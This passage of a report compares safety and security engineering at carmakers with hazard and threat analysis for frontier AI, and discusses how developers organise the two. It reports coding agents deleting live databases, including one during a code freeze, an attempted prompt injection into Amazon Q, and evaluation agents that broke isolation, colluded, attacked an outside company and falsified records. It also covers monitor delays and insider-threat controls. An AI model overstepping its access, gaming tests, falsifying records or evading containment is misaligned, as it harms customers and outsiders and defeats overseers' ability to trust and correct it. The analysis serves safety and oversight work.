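### Carmakers and suppliers in 2017

Huber and colleagues (2018) give the most detailed account of practice, and Sabaliauskaite and colleagues summarise their main findings. Huber's team interviewed eight senior people in person between February and September 2017, for about an hour each. Most were safety managers or led safety teams, and they had worked in their field for 17 years on average. Their companies all had headquarters in Europe and at least 150 employees. Most of the companies built cars or car parts, and one was in avionics.

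Only two of the eight organisations considered safety and security together from the start of development. One had dedicated security teams and internal guidelines, but the interviewee would not say how these teams worked with the safety engineers. The other ran a hazard study and a threat analysis in parallel and compared them at fixed points. It chose this arrangement partly to avoid changing its established safety process. The approach was at an early stage, and the company was still working out when the teams should meet and what they should do there.

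The other six treated security as an afterthought or did not consider it. None of the eight, including the two integrated companies, reported a joint analysis of safety and security risks. Three had no dedicated security staff and gave any security work to safety managers, system engineers or system architects.

One company kept its safety and security requirements in the same database and marked the security requirements QM, which ranks below ASIL A. It may only have meant that ASILs don't apply to security. But if "authenticate every steering request" were marked QM, a tester who sorted the database by level would find it among the lowest-ranked entries, even though it protects an ASIL D safety goal.

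The interviews suggest that limited budgets and a lack of security obligations held companies back at least as much as the lack of understanding and reluctance to change that Sabaliauskaite and colleagues blame. Three of the eight interviewees said that no security standard bound them, so they dealt with security only if a customer asked and the budget allowed it. All eight agreed that the budget limited what they could do. Lack of awareness wasn't the main obstacle, since all of them could explain the difference between safety and security, and those from the two integrated companies knew the four kinds of interaction between them.

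Existing tools made integration harder. Each company combined commercial software with programs it had written, sometimes in a toolchain unique to one project. At one company, removing a single tool had made any later change or maintenance impossible. A company in that position can't easily install a new joint tool, even a free one. Interviewees also said recertifying a system after a security incident took too long.

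### Studies since UN Regulation 155

One of the reasons companies gave in 2017 was that no security rules applied to them. Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434 have removed that reason for carmakers that sell in the EU, and these carmakers pass the requirements on to their suppliers. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, also requires manufacturers to consider cyberattacks that affect the vehicle's safety. No one seems to have repeated the 2017 interviews since these rules arrived, so the newer evidence comes from studies of different questions.

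*Managing Security Evidence in Safety-Critical Organizations* (Mohamad, Steghöfer and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 12 people at six European companies about how they manage the evidence that their products are secure. Two of the companies make vehicles, one supplies components to carmakers, one sells them engineering tools, and two work in medical technology. Interviewees' reasons for collecting evidence included Regulation 155, ISO/SAE 21434, customers' demands and the threat of lawsuits. Four of the six companies were still establishing processes and templates for security work. An interviewee at one of the vehicle makers called the industry "a bit immature when it comes to security".

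In the study's one concrete example of sharing between the fields, the component supplier stored its cybersecurity evidence in a tool originally designed for functional safety. With a shared tool, an engineer can link the test of the steering's authentication to both the cybersecurity goal and the safety goal it supports. But an interviewee at another company objected to keeping all security evidence in one place, because proof that a system is secure also attracts attackers. Companies that adopt a shared tool should therefore restrict who can open the security files, while letting safety engineers see which claims they rely on.

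Other evidence suggests that information about harm often stays in the division that produced it. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Mastering Cross-Divisional Cybersecurity Risk Management in the Automotive Industry* reports on interviews with cybersecurity professionals at six carmakers, also presented in *Cross-Divisional Cybersecurity Risk Management in Automotive* (2025). Four of the six had some strategy for managing cyber risks across vehicle engineering, production and the online services behind the car, though companies often applied these strategies inconsistently. Divisions rarely told each other about their assumptions or damage scenarios, and their risk scales were seldom compatible.

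This study compares divisions of a company, not safety and security teams, but the gap it describes matters for those teams too. Vehicle engineers know that a forged steering command can kill someone, but the people who guard the keys for signing software updates may think of a stolen key as an IT problem and protect the keys accordingly. All six interviewees rated the potential benefit of managing risks across divisions as high or very high, so the lack of common scales and procedures seems to be a bigger obstacle than doubt about the benefit.

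Trade publications give a less favourable picture, on weaker evidence. Evans (2025), in *Report published by Perforce shows heavier focus on quality and safety*, reports a software vendor's survey, which found that automotive software teams focus more on safety than on security. An opinion piece, Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity and the development of software-defined vehicles*, argues that many carmakers give both jobs to the same systems engineers, who then assume that a safe car must also be secure. The article offers no figures, but the 2017 interviewees described much the same arrangement. A single team can look fully integrated on an organisation chart even if nobody in it knows how to attack a car. Anyone who asks companies whether they have joined the two fields should also ask who does the threat analysis and what training they have.

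This kind of research has paid less attention to industrial control than to cars. *Cybersecurity Practices in Industrial Automation and Control Systems* (2026) draws on three focus groups with 11 employees of Croatian companies that build control systems for the energy, chemical and food industries. Two of the groups each consisted of a company director, a cybersecurity specialist and two control engineers. Nobody in those two groups had safety in their job title, so they are a better source on security practice than on how it fits with safety work.

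### How far to trust the interviews

The samples are very small. Even if Huber and colleagues had chosen their eight companies at random, finding two integrated ones would be consistent with a true share of about 3% to 65%. Finding no joint risk analysis among the eight would be consistent with up to 37% of companies doing it. The interviews are therefore good evidence that some established companies integrated safety and security poorly, but they give little indication of how common this was.

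Neither study chose its companies at random. Huber and colleagues found theirs through their research project's industrial network, and Mohamad and colleagues through personal contacts. Several companies that Mohamad and colleagues approached replied that the topic was on their agenda but nobody was working on it yet. The six that agreed to take part are therefore probably more advanced than average, and since even their processes were unfinished, most other companies' probably are too. Huber and colleagues also used their interviews to evaluate their own model for documenting safety and security together, and concluded that the industry needed such a model. Because they were evaluating their own work, that conclusion seems less reliable than their description of current practice.

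One of the two companies that had integrated safety and security engineering in 2017 would not describe its approach, which may have been the better one. Companies have good reasons not to publish how they find weaknesses in their products, but outsiders then can't learn from their successes or check whether they really combined safety and security work.

Nearly all of the interview evidence comes from European companies, so we can infer little from it about carmakers in Japan, China or the United States. The studies also tended to interview only one of the two teams. The 2017 interviewees were mainly safety managers, while Fraunhofer AISEC interviewed cybersecurity professionals. Interviewees may not know what the other team does with their work, such as how the security team uses a hazard list or whether safety engineers ever open security reports. A better study would interview both teams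 at the same company and ask to see documents that one team changed because of the other.

Two of eight organisations had integrated safety and security in 2017, and four of six carmakers now have a cybersecurity strategy that covers all their divisions. These figures don't show that integration has improved, because the second is about coordinating cybersecurity across a company, not integrating it with safety. Regulation 155 has made carmakers do more security work, but we don't know whether it has made them do more of that work with safety engineers.

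### Whether joint work prevents accidents

None of the interview studies measured accidents, recalls or successful attacks. Researchers have counted the hazards and conflicts that a method finds, or estimated how much money it could save. There seems to be no published comparison of harm from products developed with and without joint safety and security work.

Accident statistics are unlikely to show soon whether joint safety and security engineering makes cars safer. Investigators of the Jeep recall could not confirm any hacking among the complaints they received. If no car has crashed because of an attack, crash figures can't show which approach better prevents such crashes. Carmakers that work jointly probably also have larger security budgets, so a difference between companies might have nothing to do with joint work.

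Recalls are more common than confirmed attacks, but still too rare to test whether joint safety and security engineering helps. Suppose 4% of car models whose safety and security were engineered separately later need a recall because a security flaw endangers people, and joint engineering would halve this to 2%. Researchers would need about 1,140 models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

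Weaknesses found before release are a more practical measure. A large carmaker could randomly assign new control units to joint or separate development, then have the same penetration testers examine them all without knowing how each was developed. If the testers found an average of six dangerous weaknesses in units developed separately and four in those developed jointly, and the counts varied no more than chance would suggest, about 20 units in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The carmaker could also record how many conflicts between safety and security each team discovered after the hardware was final, and how many weeks each later security patch spent in safety verification.

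## Hazard and threat analysis for frontier AI

Carmakers can analyse power steering because they know its parts, the situations people drive in, and roughly what an attacker must do to reach it. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, know much less about how people will use their models and what the models will do. They can still do a useful hazard analysis if they limit it to a specific product. Threat analysis needs more adaptation because its usual ratings describe an outside attacker, while an AI model may itself do what its developer is trying to prevent.

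### What the methods need

The methods from cars and industrial plants depend on five preconditions to varying degrees:

| Precondition | Methods that rely on it most | Does frontier AI meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bounded system | FMEA, FMVEA, fault trees | Partly | A team can list a model's tools and permissions, but a list of the model's parts doesn't show how it will behave |
| A defined use | HARA, SAHARA, CHASSIS | Only for a specific product | A general-purpose model has no counterpart to a list of driving situations |
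| A severity scale | HARA, TARA, SAHARA, FMVEA | Mostly | Scales exist, but the boundaries between their levels are vague |
| A credible feasibility rating | TARA, FMVEA | Rarely | There is little attack history, and each new model may be more capable than the last |
| A clear line between system and attacker | TARA, the security environment in IEC TR 63069 | No | Outsiders can direct a model through text it reads, and a model can act against its instructions |

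STPA depends least on these preconditions. It needs a boundary and a list of losses, but no failure rates or attack ratings, which helps explain why several researchers have chosen it for AI.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied an AI coding agent that a generic frontier developer uses internally. They decided against FMEA because it lists failures of individual components, and against fault trees partly because a gradual loss of control may have no identifiable trigger. They drew the system boundary around the whole company, including code reviewers, monitoring staff and managers. A boundary around the model alone would have excluded human oversight. The company-wide boundary still excludes harm to society, which they treat as a loss for a different stakeholder.

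For the second precondition, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) borrows the "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, a description of the conditions in which a system should work properly, such as motorways in clear weather. Khlaaf points out that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design, not generic vehicles, and considers it unproductive to start by assessing a general-purpose model for every conceivable task. For an AI product, the description would cover its application, the people involved, the ways harm can arise, legally protected characteristics such as age or race, and the assets at risk. A coding agent's description might specify that the agent changes test copies of a customer's software and never touches live data.

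Khlaaf also adapts a severity scale from a US military standard, with four categories ranging from minor injury or negligible loss to death or irreversible environmental damage. Deleting a customer's database could fall into either of the middle categories, depending on whether the loss counts as "moderate" or worse. A developer could replace such adjectives with thresholds, such as the number of customers affected or the hours of lost service. Khlaaf leaves the likelihood of a hazard out of scope because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

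Tests can give a rough upper limit on the rate of accidental errors. Suppose a coding agent completes 10,000 test tasks without deleting any live data. The true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence), or up to about 300 deletions a day if customers give the agent a million tasks a day. This limit holds only if customers' tasks resemble the tests.

Attack feasibility is harder to rate when the model is the threat. The points scale in ISO/SAE 21434 measures an attacker's effort, but a coding agent already has access and gets its equipment from its developer. Its expertise can also change suddenly when the developer installs a new model. Carlucci and colleagues warn that monitoring calibrated to the old model may not suit the new one.

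### A coding agent that deletes a customer's data

In April 2026 a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that serves car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* reports that the agent was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the service, and used an access token with broad permissions. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

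The published accounts describe a model error, but the same loss can have other causes. In July 2025 an outsider tried to plant an instruction in Amazon Q, a coding assistant, telling it to delete users' files and cloud resources. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reports that the attack failed because the attacker had formatted the instruction incorrectly.

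An agent may also act against its instructions. The same month, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a "code freeze", when nothing was supposed to change the live system. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It is unclear whether the agent disregarded the freeze or failed to take it into account. The agent's later explanation doesn't settle this, because a model can give a plausible but wrong account of its behaviour.

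Suppose a developer analyses a coding agent by starting with hazards. The safety team writes down the loss, "a customer permanently loses data", and the hazard, "the agent can delete live data and backups without approval", then looks for whatever makes the hazard possible. In the PocketOS case, the team would probably have found the weaknesses that the company's founder later emphasised. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that a single command to the cloud provider, Railway, could delete a storage volume without confirmation. The backups were on the same volume as the live data, and broad tokens let the agent reach from one environment into another. The team could have found all of this without predicting why an agent would send the command.

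A team that starts with threats would list the database as an asset and ask how an outsider could get the agent to delete it. It would check who can change the agent's code and which documents and web pages the agent reads, since these may contain planted instructions (prompt injection). The team would also be more likely to notice that an attacker could copy the data instead of deleting it. But it could easily miss the PocketOS accident, in which there was no attacker and the agent used a valid token.

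| Cause of the deletion | Starting with hazards | Starting with threats |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | Finds the missing confirmation, the shared storage and the broad token | Likely to miss it, because there is no attacker |
| Instruction planted by an outsider | Finds the same weaknesses, but may miss how the instruction gets in | Finds the route, such as a change to the agent's code or a web page it reads |
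| Agent acts against its instructions | Finds that nothing enforces the code freeze, but may miss ways around a safeguard | Finds it only if the team treats the agent as a possible insider |

A coding agent that misuses its access resembles the inside attacker in IEC TR 63069. Security teams could reuse many of their measures against insiders, such as giving each agent only the access its task requires.

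The three causes also call for different safeguards. Requiring human confirmation can stop an error, but not an agent that can approve its own request. An instruction such as "never delete live data" protects least, since an agent may misunderstand it or follow a planted instruction instead. Delayed deletion works against all three causes as long as the agent can't shorten the delay. Railway extended its 48-hour delay after the accident and restored PocketOS's data, according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware).

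For this kind of product, it makes sense to identify the hazards first and then do a threat analysis of each safeguard. The security team would ask whether the safeguard still works if an outsider controls the agent, or if the agent itself tries to get around it.

### Harm done to a system and harm done by it

Khlaaf gives a more general reason to start with hazards. Threat modelling is meant to protect a system from its surroundings, so it is better suited to attacks on an AI system, such as theft of the model, than to harm the system causes. Khlaaf also criticises using security scoring schemes such as CVSS for AI harms, because they rate individual vulnerabilities rather than the design as a whole. Threat models are still useful within a broader safety assessment, since a threat can be a type of hazard.

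This matches the PocketOS accident, but prompt injection involves both kinds of harm, because someone first compromises the agent and the agent then harms the customer. Khlaaf's division is also harder to apply to an agent that works against its developer. The agent is then attacking the developer's own computers, so threat modelling is a natural way to analyse what it might do. Khlaaf wrote in March 2023, well before coding agents were widely able to change live systems.

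In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish safety from security by whether the harm is intentional. They point out that failures in one can lead to failures in the other. For example, prompt injection can defeat a model's safety filters, and a model that relies too heavily on its input is easier to attack. Fixes can also conflict, for example if training a model to resist attacks makes it less accurate on ordinary requests.

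Lin and colleagues want developers to manage safety and security risks within one framework, consider both from the start of design, and monitor for dangerous malfunctions and signs of intrusion together. In carmakers' terms, this is closer to an integrated method than a unified one, because each field keeps its own analysis and tools. The proposal sets out principles but gives no method for ranking a model error against an attack, which is difficult even for steering, as FMVEA's risk numbers show.

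Developers should choose safeguards for an AI agent based on whether the source of harm can adapt to them, whatever its intent. Lin and colleagues count misaligned objectives, meaning goals that differ from what the developer wanted, as a safety problem because no malicious person is involved. But a capable agent with such goals may look for a way around a barrier, as an attacker would, and a safeguard that catches only accidents, such as a checksum, would then be too weak.

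### STPA applied to AI

The strongest advocates of a single method favour STPA, the analysis of unsafe commands and feedback. Mylius found that STPA can identify causes of harm that less structured analysis of frontier AI may miss, though he accepts that other systematic methods might reach similar results. Part of his argument is that, as of September 2025, frontier developers mentioned workshops and expert discussions in their published safety frameworks, but no systematic way to identify hazards.

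Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) later extended this work in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, which provides prompts that help engineers find AI-specific causes. They note that an AI system can be both a controller and something that people control. A coding agent, for example, controls a company's software while an engineer controls the agent. They don't attempt to solve misalignment, and their framework doesn't yet fully cover multi-agent systems or self-modifying models.

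Carlucci and colleagues used STPA to examine how staff could stop a coding agent too late, either because the signal arrives late or because they recognise the problem but have to wait for approval. Using a related method on developers' published documents, they questioned whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay is fast enough. In that time, an agent that takes nine seconds per deletion could make 200 deletions. They also found that the documents name someone who can expand an AI system's deployment, but nobody with matching authority to restrict it. Companies may have such a person without disclosing it.

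Carlucci and colleagues didn't rank these problems, because outsiders lack data on how often they occur. They also used a third method, FRAM, which examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine into an accident. For example, a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation alongside its code may check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently. FRAM assumes that everyone is trying to do the job properly. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails if an agent adapts its behaviour to evade monitoring.

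STPA can also cover malicious and accidental causes in one list. SERC (2025), a US systems engineering research centre, did this for language models that look up documents before answering. Its hazard scenarios include a malicious user who produces malicious content and an innocent question that leads to unacceptable content. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that performs hazard analysis. The hazards include an unlogged model call, a report released with unresolved errors, and a system description altered to steer the results. These hazards matter to developers who want to use AI to speed up hazard analysis. Carlucci and colleagues had a model suggest loss scenarios, and they warn that this can skew which scenarios analysts consider.

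The best available test of STPA-Sec on an AI system is a war game described in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026). The system is a swarm of surveillance drones that one person supervises with the help of an AI agent. A defending team used STPA-Sec to predict attacks and choose countermeasures. An attacking team, which had incomplete knowledge of the system, used a modified version of STPA-Sec to plan its attacks.

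The attackers proposed 21 attacks. The defenders had anticipated 10 of them, and 10 of the 21 at least partly succeeded. In one successful attack, the intruders drew a drone off its route by creating ambiguous signals, which it automatically investigated. The defenders had no countermeasure. A drone can therefore carry out its orders correctly and still leave the perimeter unguarded, which is the kind of problem STPA-Sec should reveal. The defenders had also overlooked the hazard of a drone becoming uncontrollable.

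Walsh and colleagues conclude that the method helps defenders anticipate attacks, but no other team defended the same drones with a different method. Both teams used similar reasoning, so the defenders may have found these attacks easier to predict than an ordinary intruder's. Some of the results were judgements rather than outcomes of live trials. The teams concluded that they would need a practical test for an attack that used printed patterns to hide people from the drones' cameras.

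### When the tested system is the attacker

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

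OpenAI had treated the agents as the system under test, but they became attackers and targeted a company outside the evaluation. A threat analysis limited to human intruders would have missed this, and so would a hazard analysis limited to wrong answers or poor test scores.

The incident also shows how an ordinary defect can lead to an attack. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. A safety engineer might record an impossible task as a minor fault that makes a test result useless, while a security engineer might not consider it because it gives an outsider no way in. They would need to combine their analyses to ask what a persistent, capable agent does when it has no legitimate way to succeed.

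The Decoder, citing OpenAI's first report, wrote that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the evaluation. METR later concluded that they seemed mainly interested in how its automatic scoring worked. Test designers who protect only the answers would be guarding against the wrong motive. This is another reason to rate what agents can reach, as ISO/SAE 21434 does for human attackers, instead of guessing what they want.

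METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. To analyse this material, they relied heavily on AI, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted. The exact figures may therefore change, but there is no doubt that isolation failed.

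Developers can no longer assume that a test environment is secure. Ladkin advises tying any assumption of security in an industrial plant to a list of threats. The same advice applies to AI evaluations, where the list has to include the agents themselves. The team should write down claims such as "agents cannot communicate with each other" and "agents cannot reach outside companies", test each claim with capable agents, and plan for what happens if it is false. For example, a separate barrier that doesn't share software or credentials with the test environment could still protect outside companies after the first barrier fails.

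Isolation also has to withstand all the agents together. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a gap, the chance that at least one would find it would be about 70%. If that agent could tell the others, they wouldn't need to find the gap themselves. METR reports that the agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone. Testing a barrier against a single agent therefore provides little evidence of how it would hold up in a large evaluation.

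Developers also need records that agents can't alter. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated. A company that relies on an agent's own record may accept a test result or close an investigation based on false evidence.

METR has documented dozens of other such incidents across all major AI companies. The Decoder reports that METR wants the companies to log these incidents systematically and, ideally, to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. Designers of the next evaluation could use such a log to see which barriers agents have already got past. The log wouldn't provide a dependable probability of the next attack, since both the agents and the barriers keep changing.

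## Organising safety and security work at frontier AI developers

A frontier developer that does both a hazard analysis and a threat analysis has to decide who does each one, and who can stop a model if the results are bad. Carmakers and their suppliers offer precedents for four arrangements: separate teams with synchronisation points, one merged function, one discipline housed within the other, and separate teams under a joint release authority. The published policies of OpenAI and Anthropic come closest to a joint release authority. The main weakness of this arrangement is that a release decision comes too late to cover evaluations, and it was during an evaluation that agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

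### Four arrangements

SAE J3061's parallel processes are the precedent for having separate safety and security teams that compare results at fixed synchronisation points. One company in the 2017 interviews chose this arrangement partly to avoid changing a safety process that already worked. The arrangement fails when the teams meet at the wrong time. Suppose a safety team tests a coding agent on copies of customers' data and approves it. A month later, the security team gives the agent a broad access token so that it can install software. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but together they let the agent delete a live database. A synchronisation point prevents this only if it comes after both decisions and before anyone uses the agent.

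J3061 also allows one combined process, and a developer could go further and merge the teams. The same people would then see both the test results and the request for the token. A merged team suits a small company with one product. In a larger company, specialists in model behaviour may know little about intrusions, and a manager who is short of time can cut safety or security work without another department noticing.

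Putting one discipline under the other is cheaper still. Some of the companies interviewed in 2017 gave security work to safety managers or other engineers. The priorities of the discipline in charge tend to take precedence, as at the company that marked its security requirements QM. At an AI developer, either discipline could be in charge. Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a safety risk, and a developer that shares this view might ask its safety team to watch for misuse. That team knows what the model can do, but it may have little experience of protecting the model's weights, the learned numbers that someone would have to take to steal the model. A security team in charge of safety may neglect accidents like the one at PocketOS, which involved no attacker.

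A joint release authority keeps both the safety and the security specialists and makes someone responsible for settling their disputes. In TOMSAC, the developers and both specialist teams must agree on the risk levels before the design continues. At ASIL D, ISO 26262 also requires an assessor from outside the responsible department. The arrangement fails if the decision-makers see only reassuring summaries, or if they are also responsible for meeting the launch date.

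### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide the work

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different functions, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A model that reaches the "High" capability threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

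Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

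The documents are less specific about who does the daily work. The table combines the policies above with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules.

| Task | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluations | Names no responsible team; outside experts may advise the Safety Advisory Group | Internal subject experts assess the risks and draft a report |
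| Protection of model weights | Part of the company's information security programme | Governance section names no owner |
| Misuse monitoring | Uses automated detection and human review, but names no team | Governance section names no owner |
| Incident response | Response teams, with separate plans for AI safety and cybersecurity | Governance section names no owner |
| Stopping a release | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |

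Both companies certainly have staff who protect model weights and respond to incidents, but outsiders can check only some of the details. OpenAI lists a Head of Safety Systems, a Head of Preparedness and a Chief Information Security Officer among those who may propose changes to its governance framework, which suggests separate functions with separate heads.

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover security, safeguards on use, and alignment (whether the model behaves as intended) in one document. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted version, so a security engineer can notice a mistaken assumption in the safety analysis. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months, not with every model. If it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. An internal review may happen much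 sooner, but the policy doesn't set a deadline for one before internal use begins.

OpenAI has two incident plans, so its responders also have to choose which one to use. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary advice from three US agencies, distinguishes a control incident, in which an AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system is the target. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without instructions causes both at once. If an outsider planted the instruction, the agencies don't treat the agent's action as the primary cause of a control incident. Responders may need days to find out whether an outsider was involved, so they have to choose a plan before they know.

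OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's joint alarm, which alerts the safety, security and research teams together when a critical security boundary appears to have been breached. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a sensible point at which to merge safety and security work, because nobody has to classify the incident first. But the alert may take another 30 minutes to go out after the monitoring system detects something, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. The alarm can limit a long campaign, but stopping fast damage requires an automatic barrier.

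### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that on 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The company had been expected to use it in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex the following month. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that safety head Saachi Jain named two evaluations in which the model did worse than its predecessor, one on staying within the authorised scope of a task and the other on reporting the actions it had taken.

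These were alignment tests, but a security team needs both results. An agent that exceeds its scope is more likely to test the limits of its access, and one that misreports its actions makes its account useless to investigators. If OpenAI had released the model anyway, its security engineers would have needed to tighten the agent's permissions and keep records that the agent couldn't influence. A safety team should therefore send such results to the security team even when the model passes.

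The decision shows that a developer's internal process can stop a commercially important product. It is weaker evidence for any particular team structure, since a merged team could have reached the same decision. The decision also came at the end of development, when people inside the company could already have been exposed to the same behaviour.

### Treating models as insiders

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed in October 2026 that companies treat advanced models like powerful insiders who may make mistakes or be compromised. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*.

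Other developers' documents contain similar ideas. OpenAI lists both employee screening and the isolation of running models under "insider threats". Once its models can automate AI research, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. The safety and security teams would then use the same logs.

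The comparison with an insider lets security teams reuse familiar measures, such as requiring a second person to approve dangerous actions. It also covers all three causes of the database's deletion, since an insider can make a mistake, follow a forged instruction or act against orders.

Controls designed for employees are less helpful for AI models, which differ in number and motives. Companies rarely have to plan for 1,200 employees who start work on the same day and share every trick they find, as copies of a model might. The threat of dismissal or prosecution deters people, but there is little reason to expect it to restrain a model. Two copies of the same model are also a poor substitute for two independent approvers, because both may make the same mistake. Stopping a model also needs some safety engineering. An agent halted halfway through moving a database could leave the database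 unusable, so the safety team has to define a safe state in which to stop, as carmakers do for steering.

If a company applies Nadella's principle by making its existing insider-threat staff responsible for AI agents, it has made safety part of its security work. The principle would work better if the safety team told those staff which errors to expect from each model and how often those errors occurred in tests.

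### What California and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Senate Bill 53) and the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both concern safety and security. OpenAI responds to both with one document. It serves as California's required framework for managing catastrophic risks and, for the EU, as the public summary of a framework that must cover systemic risks and adequate cybersecurity.

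The safety and security teams' duties arise at different times. Safety staff assess whether a model's risks are acceptable and document the reasons in a model report. Security staff protect unreleased weights against outsiders and employees. Both may have to supply facts when the company reports an incident to the authorities. For models under the EU rules, OpenAI will update the report if something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk, and it will consider updating the reports on its most capable models every six months. It reviews the whole framework at least once a year.

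OpenAI meets these duties with separate chapters, two incident plans and two legal entities, one responsible for California and one for the EU. A developer can apparently comply without merging its safety and security teams or publishing how they work together, whereas the carmakers' standards at least require them to communicate.

The July 2026 attack exposed a gap in both the California and EU regimes. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but the EU rules don't require an independent outside investigation. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. This kind of definition helps decide which risks deserve the most effort, but it is a poor guide to which incidents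 are worth investigating. For example, NHTSA obtained the Jeep recall even though no accident was on record.

California's approach may still change in practice. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that the choices the state makes while implementing the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and around the world.

### Synchronisation points before training, internal use and release

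Carmakers schedule synchronisation points around design stages. For a frontier model, the natural points are before a large training run, before employees start using the model and before customers get it. OpenAI's November 2026 *Managing frontier AI risk* already groups its safeguards by research, internal deployment and external deployment.

Before training, the safety team would describe what the model may learn to do and which tasks could reward cheating. The security team would show that the training environment can contain a model with those abilities. Before internal use, the safety team would provide test results on whether the model stays within the scope of its task and reports its work honestly, and the security team would set the model's permissions based on those results. Before release, both teams would compare the evidence on misuse, the protection of the weights and the plan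 for incidents. One executive who isn't responsible for meeting the launch date should be able to block the next step at all three points.

The first point matters most because it comes before the model can do any damage. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

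The three reviews would take only 48 person-days per model if eight people spent two days on each. Acting on the findings can take far more resources. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the inference (model use) being monitored. Many research tasks had to wait until engineers had moved them to more secure environments. This kind of wait can delay safety research too, so OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first.

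Speed is therefore a serious objection, especially for a company whose competitors don't pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. In its current policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace. This argument is stronger against a long unilateral pause than against a two-day review, and it doesn't justify starting a training run before checking whether the agents can reach the internet.

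A fixed schedule is also weak because a model keeps changing during training. The developer should repeat the first review whenever the model gets a new tool, a new type of task or access to another network. It should also set a maximum interval between reviews for runs in which nothing seems to change.

### An interface agreement for frontier models

Like a car's steering controller, a frontier model passes through several organisations. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, the services that host models, the businesses that deploy them and users to secure the systems they each control. That is necessary, but nearly all the flaws that Checkoway and colleagues found in 2011 were at the boundaries between different companies' code. At PocketOS, the agent, the token and the cloud service's delete command came from different parties,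 and their combination caused the damage.

An interface agreement would also assign responsibility for the boundaries. The example below is for a coding agent. "Host" means the cloud provider that runs the developer's models.

| Duty | Developer | Host | Outside tester | Firm building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the weights | Decides who may use them | Secures the machines and reports intrusions | Works in the developer's secure environment | Has access only to the model's answers |
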